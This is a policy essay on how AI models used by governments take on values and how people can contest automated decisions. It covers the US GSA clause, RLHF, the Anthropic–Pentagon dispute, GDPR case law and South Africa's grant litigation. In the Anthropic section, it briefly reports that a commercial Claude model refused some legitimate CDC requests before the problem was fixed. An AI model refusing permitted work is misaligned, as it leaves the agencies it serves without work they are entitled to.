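The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has made the most visible attempt to turn the principles into contract terms. Its March 2026 draft would have banned "partisan or ideological judgments" and barred contractors from refusing to produce an output because of their own discretionary policies, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government*. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* adds that contractors would have had to license their systems for any lawful government purpose.

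The GSA revised its draft AI clause in June, but Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The final clause mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective, and must ensure it acknowledges uncertainty. They have seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend the model at any time (FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and overrides the contractor's conflicting terms, but the GSA must still complete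 formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it showed how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement had been. But contractors must still, on request, supply documents and testing methods tied to the principles. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people (FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*). A contractor can measure how often its model gets dates wrong but cannot know in advance which topics an official will consider ideological.

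### The case for the order and the objection to it

The administration argues that some developers put their social aims ahead of accuracy. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. It also cites a model that would produce images celebrating the achievements of people of other races but not of white people. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes the order as protecting Americans from such outputs. Trump said that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

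Part of this argument should appeal to people who dislike the order's politics. Nobody elected the companies that train these models, and a person has good reason to object if a company's undisclosed opinions affect a decision on her visa. The order also applies only to what the government buys, and says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

But the order defines ideology largely through one side's ideas. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI, and Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* raises the question of what being free of such dogmas would mean in practice. Suppose an agency asks a model whether arrest records are a sound basis for a risk score. As the COMPAS dispute showed, an accurate answer has to consider whether police arrest one group more often for the same conduct. A developer afraid of losing its contract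 might train the model to avoid the subject. The model would then be less truthful but still look neutral.

The exception for judgements the user requests is a more serious problem when the state uses a model to make decisions about people. An immigration official could instruct the model to resolve every doubt against the applicant, and the neutrality principle would allow it because the user requested that judgement. The order restrains the developer's values much more than the government's. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration with a political agenda could interpret even the softened GSA clause broadly. A later administration with the opposite agenda could do the same.

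### How training puts values into a model

Training a model to give preferred answers usually starts with raters, who read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so for many questions the choice of contractor affected which answer was picked.

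Developers then fit a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score, to the raters' choices. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability:

1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the prediction is that people will choose each one half the time. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

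Companies also use written principles. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues had a model, rather than people, compare answers for harmful content, using a list of principles. The company chooses the list, writes the raters' guidelines and supplies a system prompt, and the agency can add its own instructions. Earlier training data also influences the model, much as past checks shaped the Dutch benefits model. The executive order forbids only judgements that a developer encodes intentionally, so it does not clearly cover a slant that results from hiring similar raters without considering their politics.

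### Counting raters without counting what they stand to lose

Suppose 100 raters compare two draft policies for people who have overstayed a visa. The strict draft would deport them all, while the lenient one would make exceptions for hardship. Sixty raters slightly prefer the strict draft, but it would gravely harm the other 40 by deporting their relatives. If the strict draft is worth 1 point to each of the 60 and −10 points to each of the others, its total effect is 60 − 400, or −340.

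The raters judge only which draft is better, and they prefer the strict one by 60 to 40. The reward model therefore scores it about 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40). Training can turn this modest majority into a nearly uniform policy. The standard method multiplies the model's original odds of choosing the strict draft by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If the model originally chose each draft half the time and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the trained model recommends the strict draft about 98 per cent of the time.

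Strength of feeling can still affect the result indirectly. If the 60 cared so little that they picked the strict draft only 55 per cent of the time, the draft would get 33 votes and lose. But a rater who always follows a slight preference counts as much as one whose family faces deportation. The raters may also include nobody at risk of deportation, in which case the data do not reflect the harm at all.

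*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this kind of training implicitly combines people's preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often it beats the alternatives. Adding a bad alternative can therefore change the winner. Suppose the company adds a third draft that ends enforcement altogether. The 60 prefer strict to lenient and lenient to no enforcement, while the 40 prefer lenient to no enforcement and no enforcement to strict. If every rater compares every pair, the strict draft wins 120 comparisons, the lenient one 140 and the third 40. The lenient draft now beats the strict one overall, although no rater has changed their preference between the two.

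So whoever selects the answers for comparison has some power over the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences. They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that developers can see where people disagree. In the example, developers would see a wide range for the strict draft, but someone would still have to decide whether the 40 should be able to block it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use the theory of voting to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it.

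### Evidence of political slant

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had roughly 10,000 Americans judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Across 180,126 judgements, people, even Democrats, saw nearly all the leading models as left-leaning. One widely used model seemed to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and people considered them less slanted.

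This is good evidence for the administration's claim that many Americans see a tilt, since people on both sides reported it, but it does not show that the answers were wrong. If one party's voters are more often mistaken about some fact, a correct answer will seem slanted to them. Making that answer more ambivalent would make it less truthful, so the order's two principles can conflict.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a test by Anthropic, checked whether AI models were equally helpful with both requests in 1,350 mirrored pairs, such as an argument for one party's policy and the same kind of argument for the other's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96 per cent, Anthropic's two models in 94 and 95, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 and Meta's Llama 4 in 66. Anthropic had an interest in the result and graded the responses with one of its own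 models rather than relying on readers' impressions. All the models tested are now more than a year old.

Both studies tested what models write about politics. A model that helps equally with Republican and Democratic speeches might still rate asylum seekers from one country as not credible more often than those from another. An agency would have to test the model on case files to check for that.

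### Unequal weights on lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) tried to measure models' unstated values. They repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes, then fitted a number to each outcome, called its utility, so that the utilities together made the observed choices as likely as possible. By varying how many people each outcome affected, they calculated an exchange rate between lives in different countries. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. When models are asked directly, their usual answer is that all lives are equal.

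If such weights affected official decisions, the result would be a bias by nationality that nobody had chosen or disclosed. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences models express are often unstable. Small changes in how a question was presented could change the results, and in a case study the ranking of lives depended heavily on forcing the model to choose. The ten-to-one figure should therefore not be read as a fixed value that GPT-4o applies everywhere.

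The criticism is only partly reassuring, because an immigration office that asks a model to rank two applicants for one place also forces a choice. Unequal weights could appear there even if they vanish when the model is allowed to call the applicants equal. Sadhu and colleagues found in human rights cases that rewording a question can also change a model's verdict, so the office should test the model with the exact instructions its officials will use.

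### Anthropic's dispute with the defence department

The executive order concerns the values inside a model, but a developer can also impose values by contract. From 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used versions of Anthropic's Claude built for national security work. Its contract allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses".

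Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two. The emails and statements in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) give its reasons. The company did not think Claude could operate autonomous weapons reliably. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enabled things that existing law "was not written to address". He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

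The department held that a vendor should not restrict what the law permits. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" provision. In his memo, he described the change as replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not agree within three days, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

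Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, writing that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a risk. The GSA also ended its agreement with Anthropic.

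Thayer (2026) makes the department's case in more measured terms in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces operational uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. That concern is reasonable, because a commander should know before an operation whether the software will do what he asks.

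The record contains one example of a model refusing government work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that the agency suspected malice. The defence department had a different version, and the court found that the two restrictions on its use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model, the court found.

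### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged his use of each in a separate court. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue there covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the court held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. It also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. The government's actions did not suggest a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude only days before the ban, and the department kept negotiating a contract with the company after the ban.

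On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that any person will sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulating its design (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*), and it considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the department had acted over the contract, not Anthropic's public statements.

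Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and concluded that manipulation required subversion or deception. She warned that the government could otherwise designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. Seventeen former national security officials argued similarly in October that the ruling would discourage companies from building safeguards (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

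The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force, so defence contractors still cannot use Claude in their work for the department (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

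Both courts were deciding how far the government may go against a company that refuses its terms, not whether a developer or the government should set limits on surveillance. The California court said the department was free to choose another vendor, and Anthropic never disputed this. The D.C. Circuit's reading seems too broad, because almost every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under that reading, a company could count as a supply chain risk because of its restrictions even if it disclosed them in full, as the executive order encourages.

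The government has a better claim than Amodei to direct military operations, because voters can remove it but not him. But an "all lawful uses" term protects Americans from surveillance only as well as existing law does, and Anthropic complained that the law is out of date. Anthropic's own restriction offered little lasting protection either, since the department could buy from a competitor that had none. Congress could limit the department's surveillance by law, whichever model it used.

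### Other ways to choose the values

One proposal is to ask the public which principles a model should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on such principles. The resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and was about as capable.

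The method kept statements that had support across the different groups of participants. It left out one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about them. A model used in a detention or deportation case must choose between those priorities. Public input can identify principles most people share, but cases where people disagree have to be decided some other way.

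Another proposal is to offer several models with openly declared values. This suits chatbots, because users can pick the model they trust. But a visa applicant cannot choose which model the ministry uses, and an official who can choose may pick the strictest. The ministry could instead run three models on every file and send an official the files on which the models disagree. If they disagreed on 100 of 1,000 files, the official would know which cases depended on contested values. All three models could still have made the same errors on the other 900, especially if their developers had trained them on similar text.

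A legislature could settle the trade-off itself. In the invented vote on visa overstayers, a statute might forbid removal when it would separate a child from their only carer, except after a conviction for a serious crime. The 40 people at risk could argue for that exception in public, and an applicant could cite it on appeal. Legislators can also ignore a minority, and no statute can define every borderline case of hardship or credibility. But a rule in a statute is easier to find and contest than a preference inside a reward model. (Whether a vote is enough to authorise such decisions is a further question.)

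In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel, Park and colleagues (2025) argue that complete neutrality is neither achievable nor always desirable, because people disagree about what it means, and training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. They think developers should still approximate neutrality, and describe eight techniques for doing so, such as having a model decline to answer, present several reasonable views, or disclose its leaning.

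Some of these techniques work better for a conversation than for a decision. Presenting both sides of an immigration debate doesn't settle whether a particular man can stay, and if the model declines to answer, an official still has to decide. But an agency that treats neutrality as a matter of degree can measure it. It could write 200 pairs of asylum files that are alike except that one applicant opposed a left-wing government and the other a right-wing one, with equally strong evidence of persecution. If the model accepted 70 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of the other, the agency would have a clear reason to correct it or stop using it. The agency would also have to publish the files and the largest gap it would accept, so that people who disagreed with its idea of equal evidence could challenge it.

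## Rights to an explanation in Europe and South Africa

People can argue with the facts and values behind an automated decision only if someone tells them what these were. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people some right to this information, and the newer AI Act adds another. In South Africa, campaigners used the constitution to challenge an automated welfare system that gave applicants little chance to explain their bank statements.

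### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of benefits would. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed to it, or a law authorises it. The first two exceptions explicitly require that the person can contest the decision with a human being, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's article *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). A benefits agency would normally use the third, which requires safeguards but leaves most of their content to the legislature.

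An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve every output, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidance that token human involvement does not count. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, extended the article to scores that someone else acts on.

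SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the court relied on the German judges' description of the facts, in which a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

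The court also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender would not have the information to explain it, as the law firm TLT points out. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people without their having to invoke it. Michalsons notes that the German court still had to decide whether an exemption in national law allowed the scoring.

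Under the ruling, a government agency's legal position may depend on how often its officials follow a score. If they refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with a high score, the score probably counts as the decision, but if they read each file and refuse 60, it probably counts as advice. The court set no percentage. A claimant cannot work out the rate from her own file, so she may need figures on other applicants' cases to use this right.

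### Why a formula is not enough

When a decision counts as automated, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated the customer a poor risk.

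The court ruled that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Sending a complex formula would not be enough. A detailed description of every step would not be enough either, because the customer could not be expected to follow it. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how much a change in the data would have changed the result.

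A company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The EU's Court of Justice therefore rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. The person may never see the formula, but the regulator or court will. In the Loomis case, by contrast, the Wisconsin judges ruled without seeing how COMPAS worked.

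### Two explanations of the same refusal

Suppose a city helps people on low incomes with their rent, and hires a company to give each application a risk score from 0 to 100. Officials refuse almost everyone who scores above 70. A cleaner scores 74, and when she asks why, the city replies:

> We calculated your score as 35 + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₆x₄₆ = 74. Annex B lists the 46 weights and the variable codes.

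This is accurate but useless to her. A letter saying only that she did not meet the city's risk criteria would be no better, because she could not tell what to dispute. An adequate explanation might be:

> A computer program gave your application a risk score of 74. Our officials refuse almost all applications that score above 70, and they refused yours for that reason. The program compares your details with those of past applicants whose claims contained errors. Everyone starts with 35 points. Our records show a second adult at your address, which added 20. Having three employers in the past year added 14, and an earlier claim in another city added 9. Your low savings took off 4. Without the second adult, your score would have been 54. If any of these details is wrong or needs explaining, you can write to us or visit our office by 30 June. An official who has not handled your application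 will review it and can disregard the score.

The cleaner realises that the second adult is a lodger who moved out in January, and she can prove it with his new lease. She can also object that short cleaning contracts are not a sign of dishonesty, although the official may not be able to change the 14 points. If the city says that only the company understands the score, she can use the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the company owes her an explanation.

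The city can write this letter because the score is a sum of points. If a language model had recommended the refusal, an equally clear letter might not give the real reason.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even when an official makes the decision, if the official bases it on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

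High-risk uses include deciding who gets benefits, examining asylum and visa applications, and some police work. But the AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's formula would therefore fall outside Article 86, although Article 22 of the GDPR could cover similar decisions in the EU if no official was meaningfully involved.

The Act also requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, to register its use in an EU database, and to tell people when it helps decide their cases. These protections are weaker in policing and migration, where the state uses the most force. Authorities register those systems in a part of the database the public cannot see, and separate rules let police restrict what they tell people. EU or national law can also make exceptions to Article 86.

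The main high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, policing and migration, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 covers only systems classed as high-risk, so it is unlikely to help many people before those dates. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

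### A large fine and looser rules

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for unlawful automated decisions to suspend drivers who had low ratings or whom it suspected of fraud. Uber also permanently removed drivers with persistently low ratings. Mills & Reeve puts the fine at almost 2 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover, and says Uber has appealed. The fine is 300 times the one the same regulator imposed on the Dutch tax authority for its use of nationality data. Fining a tax authority is also a weaker deterrent, because the fine moves public money from one part of the state to another.

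In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The change would matter less to public bodies, which can rely on laws that authorise their decisions. Mills & Reeve, writing a year after the proposal, still describes the existing article.

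Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave organisations more grounds for automating decisions, but they must tell people about these decisions and offer a way to get a human review.

### South Africa's grant and the deposits that counted as income

In South Africa, applicants for the Social Relief of Distress grant could know exactly why the system had rejected them and still be unable to correct the decision. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for unemployed adults during the pandemic. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month to about 8.5 million people. Applicants must apply online and have a monthly income of no more than R624.

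Each month the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) automatically checks applicants' bank accounts. It also looks for their names in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. If deposits in a month exceed R624, the system rejects the applicant, whatever the money was for.

Two lawyers writing in Daily Maverick give the example of an unemployed person who collects money from relatives for an aunt's funeral. If the relatives send R3,000 and all of it goes to the undertaker, the system still counts it as income. Money that moves within a household can also count twice. If a husband and wife each earn R400 and he sends her his R400 for groceries, her account shows R800 and she loses the grant.

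In January 2025 the Pretoria High Court declared much of the system unconstitutional (Twala 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*). Judge Leonard Twala held that income means money someone receives regularly from work, business or investments. Neither a single deposit nor the yearly average used in Robodebt proves that a person has such income.

Twala also struck down the database checks, which both sides accepted were unreliable, and called it "absurd" to expect applicants to keep the government's records up to date. People could appeal against a rejection, but only online and without new evidence, so they could not submit a funeral invoice. The government had conceded that these appeals were too narrow. Twala ordered it to accept new evidence on appeal and let people apply in person.

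Policy choices, as well as the software, excluded these people. New regulations in April 2022 required online applications and made the bank check decisive. Applications then fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall in approvals to the digital process, but the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Officials had also chosen to count every deposit as income, so a clerk applying that definition by hand would have rejected an applicant over the funeral money too.

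### The government's appeal

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. Gilbert Marcus, for the Treasury, argued that public money needs protection from fraud, that any system on this scale requires compromises, and that the High Court had not sufficiently considered the separation of powers when it told the government how to spend. He put the cost of the changes at between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*.

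Herman van Eeden, speaking for SASSA and the social development department, told the court that the system held about 15 million people and that replacing automation with human staff would cause "administrative paralysis", according to SABC News' *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access* (2026). He said anyone wrongly excluded because of outdated data could appeal, and applicants could get help from call centres and self-help kiosks. One judge asked why people "without the means to even buy a cellphone" could not get help at SASSA's offices.

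The cost estimate is of little use for judging the bank checks, because it depends on how far the government raises the grant and the income limit. The government estimated in the High Court that leaving out irregular deposits could bring the cost of the grant to R60 billion a year. At R370 a month, that would cover about 13.5 million people, fewer than the 18.3 million the government thought might be eligible.

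Jason Brickhill, representing the two organisations that brought the case, argued that if the state cannot afford to pay everyone who meets its rules, it can tighten the rules openly. He said affordability "can never justify arbitrary exclusions".

Van Eeden's point about scale is stronger, since officials could not interview 15 million people every month. But SASSA could keep the automatic check and ask people for an explanation only when their deposits exceed the limit. It would need staff to read the replies, though far fewer than it would need to handle every case.

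The court had not given judgment by 25 November 2026, when the department said it could not finalise its policy on basic income support until the court ruled (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). Meanwhile, the High Court's orders have not taken effect (Sowetan, 2026, *Why government is challenging ruling on 'exclusionary' SRD grant*).

### What one person's explanation cannot show

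Most people do not challenge official decisions, even when they can. In 2024–25 Australia's health department received fewer than one request for review per 1,000 aged care assessments. Many applicants may have been content with the result, but people who need care or money urgently are often the least able to pursue an appeal. If an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 50 appeal, at least 950 get no remedy, however well the agency explained its decisions.

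An explanation of one case also does not reveal a pattern. The cleaner can see that she lost 20 points because of the second adult, but not whether the city's address records are wrong more often for immigrant families. Amsterdam found the bias in its welfare model by counting errors in each group. An agency can also correct the cases it loses and carry on with the rest, as happened with Robodebt.

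### Pamuk's case for public justification

In *Beyond Transparency*, the Oxford political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that the usual kinds of explanation can increase people's dependence on the state or on experts. Telling someone what would have changed the result helps her get what she wants, but it also gives the state power over how she lives. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents to move house or get mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. They would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them.

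This objection is weaker when the explanation exposes a mistake, because the cleaner does not have to change her life to prove that the lodger has left. The objection would apply if the city advised her to stay with one employer.

Pamuk argues that publishing technical details does not solve the problem, because the public needs experts to interpret them. Those experts often come from the companies that built the systems. One common way to explain a complicated model is to build a simpler one that imitates it. The experts decide what to simplify, and they can leave out something important by mistake or on purpose.

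Pamuk wants officials to give a "system-level justification" instead, which means defending in public what they designed the system to achieve, how well it does this, and who gains or loses from it. She applies this to the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy, announced in March 2025, which uses AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. Giving students a list of suspicious phrases would mainly teach them what not to write. She would ask how officials defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used to train the system, and how they weighed mistaken revocations against missed supporters.

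Pamuk's most persuasive example is the algorithm the UK used to set A-level grades in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages. According to Pamuk, this explanation let people connect those choices to the unfair results. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned, although she believes the algorithm broke no law. The explanations may have mattered less than she suggests, because students could already see their grades.

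The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that administrative law does not require an intuitive link between the data and the decision. Pamuk accepts that this may be true of existing law but thinks democracy requires more. A learned model can create new winners and losers, so she compares adopting one to changing the budget or welfare rules, which politicians have to defend. This is a good reason to demand a public justification, but it gives a judge no guidance on an unfair decision that the public has accepted.

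Pamuk admits that her proposal needs an engaged public and effective ways to punish officials. The A-level students had both, and they could organise because they received their grades at the same time. People who lose a small monthly grant find out separately and have less influence. A majority might also approve of treating welfare claimants harshly, even after hearing an honest justification for it. Individual rights protect people in that position and can also produce a remedy sooner, which matters to someone who cannot pay her rent.

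Public debate may not settle disagreements about facts. Allegheny County published a great deal about its child protection score, yet researchers still disagree about whether it increases racial disparities. Pamuk blames the county's officials for not defending their goals and trade-offs in a public forum. They should do so, but the researchers would still disagree until someone produced better evidence.

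South African constitutional law offers one way to get a justification for a whole system without waiting for public pressure. In *Mazibuko*, a 2009 water case that Twala cites, the Constitutional Court held that a government defending a challenged social policy must disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants could therefore challenge the grant rules on behalf of millions of people who had never appealed. They began the case in July 2023, and more than three years later there is still no final ruling.

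## Who can be held responsible for an automated mistake

Even after an agency explains a wrongful decision, the person harmed may still want to know who was to blame and who will compensate her. Some philosophers argue that there may be nobody to blame if a machine learned its behaviour for itself. This is the original version of the responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary products, where blame goes to whoever had control. A man who uses a candle properly and burns his house down is responsible, because he knew what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

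Machines that keep learning while in use don't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to improve, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this one.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the same reasoning to weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The two philosophers' argument can be put in five steps:

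1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee it.
2. A machine that learns can cause harm that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or prevent.
3. The makers and users do not deserve blame for that harm.
4. The machine does not deserve blame either.
5. So nobody deserves blame.

Sparrow defends the fourth step by arguing that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment requires something that can suffer. If someone dismantled the aircraft and it later turned out to be innocent, nobody would feel that it had been terribly wronged. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who choose whom to shoot and so are not fully under their commanders' control, but are too young to bear the blame themselves.

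Matthias concluded that society cannot do without learning machines and will have to change its moral practice and laws. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

### Choosing to use the machine

One reply is that whoever decided to use the machine can be held responsible. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be to blame for the civilians it unlawfully kills. Sparrow had already considered this reply, comparing the case to an officer who fires long-range artillery, accepts that some shells will miss, and is responsible when they do. But he thought the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would be held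 responsible for choices she did not make.

The reply works better for government agencies than for Sparrow's aircraft, because an agency decides thousands of similar cases and can measure how often it is wrong. If an official orders 5,000 fraud findings knowing that 10 in every 100 are false, she knows that her agency will falsely accuse about 500 people. Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run well doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. The official likewise cannot say which 500 people will be falsely accused, but that hardly excuses her. The reply fails only where the agency tested the system properly and the system still went wrong in a way that nobody had reason to expect.

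Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that there will be mistakes for which no one is responsible, but think these need not trouble us. They argue that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable care, and that society tolerates this if the risk is as low as technology allows and no one bears too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves experts to decide how much risk is reasonable. Fraud detection also differs from bridges because the people at risk from a bridge collapse mostly get to use the bridge, while a claimant whom the state falsely accuses of fraud gets very little from the detection system.

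An official could also agree in advance to answer for whatever the system does, much as ministers answer for their departments. This would be fairer than blaming her afterwards without warning, since she could have refused the job, and it would give her a reason to test the software. The victim would have someone to hold to account, though the official would not be guilty of an error she could not have prevented. The agreement is worth much less if a junior employee signs it because his manager told him to.

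### Four kinds of responsibility

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has concentrated too much on blame, which they call culpability. They distinguish it from three other kinds of responsibility. Moral accountability is the ability to explain your conduct to other people, and a doctor loses some of it if her diagnosis comes from software she does not understand. Public accountability, as Bovens defined it, is an official's duty to justify her conduct to a forum. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm, and it goes unmet when the people who build or use a system do not realise they have this duty, or lack the skill or motivation to carry it out.

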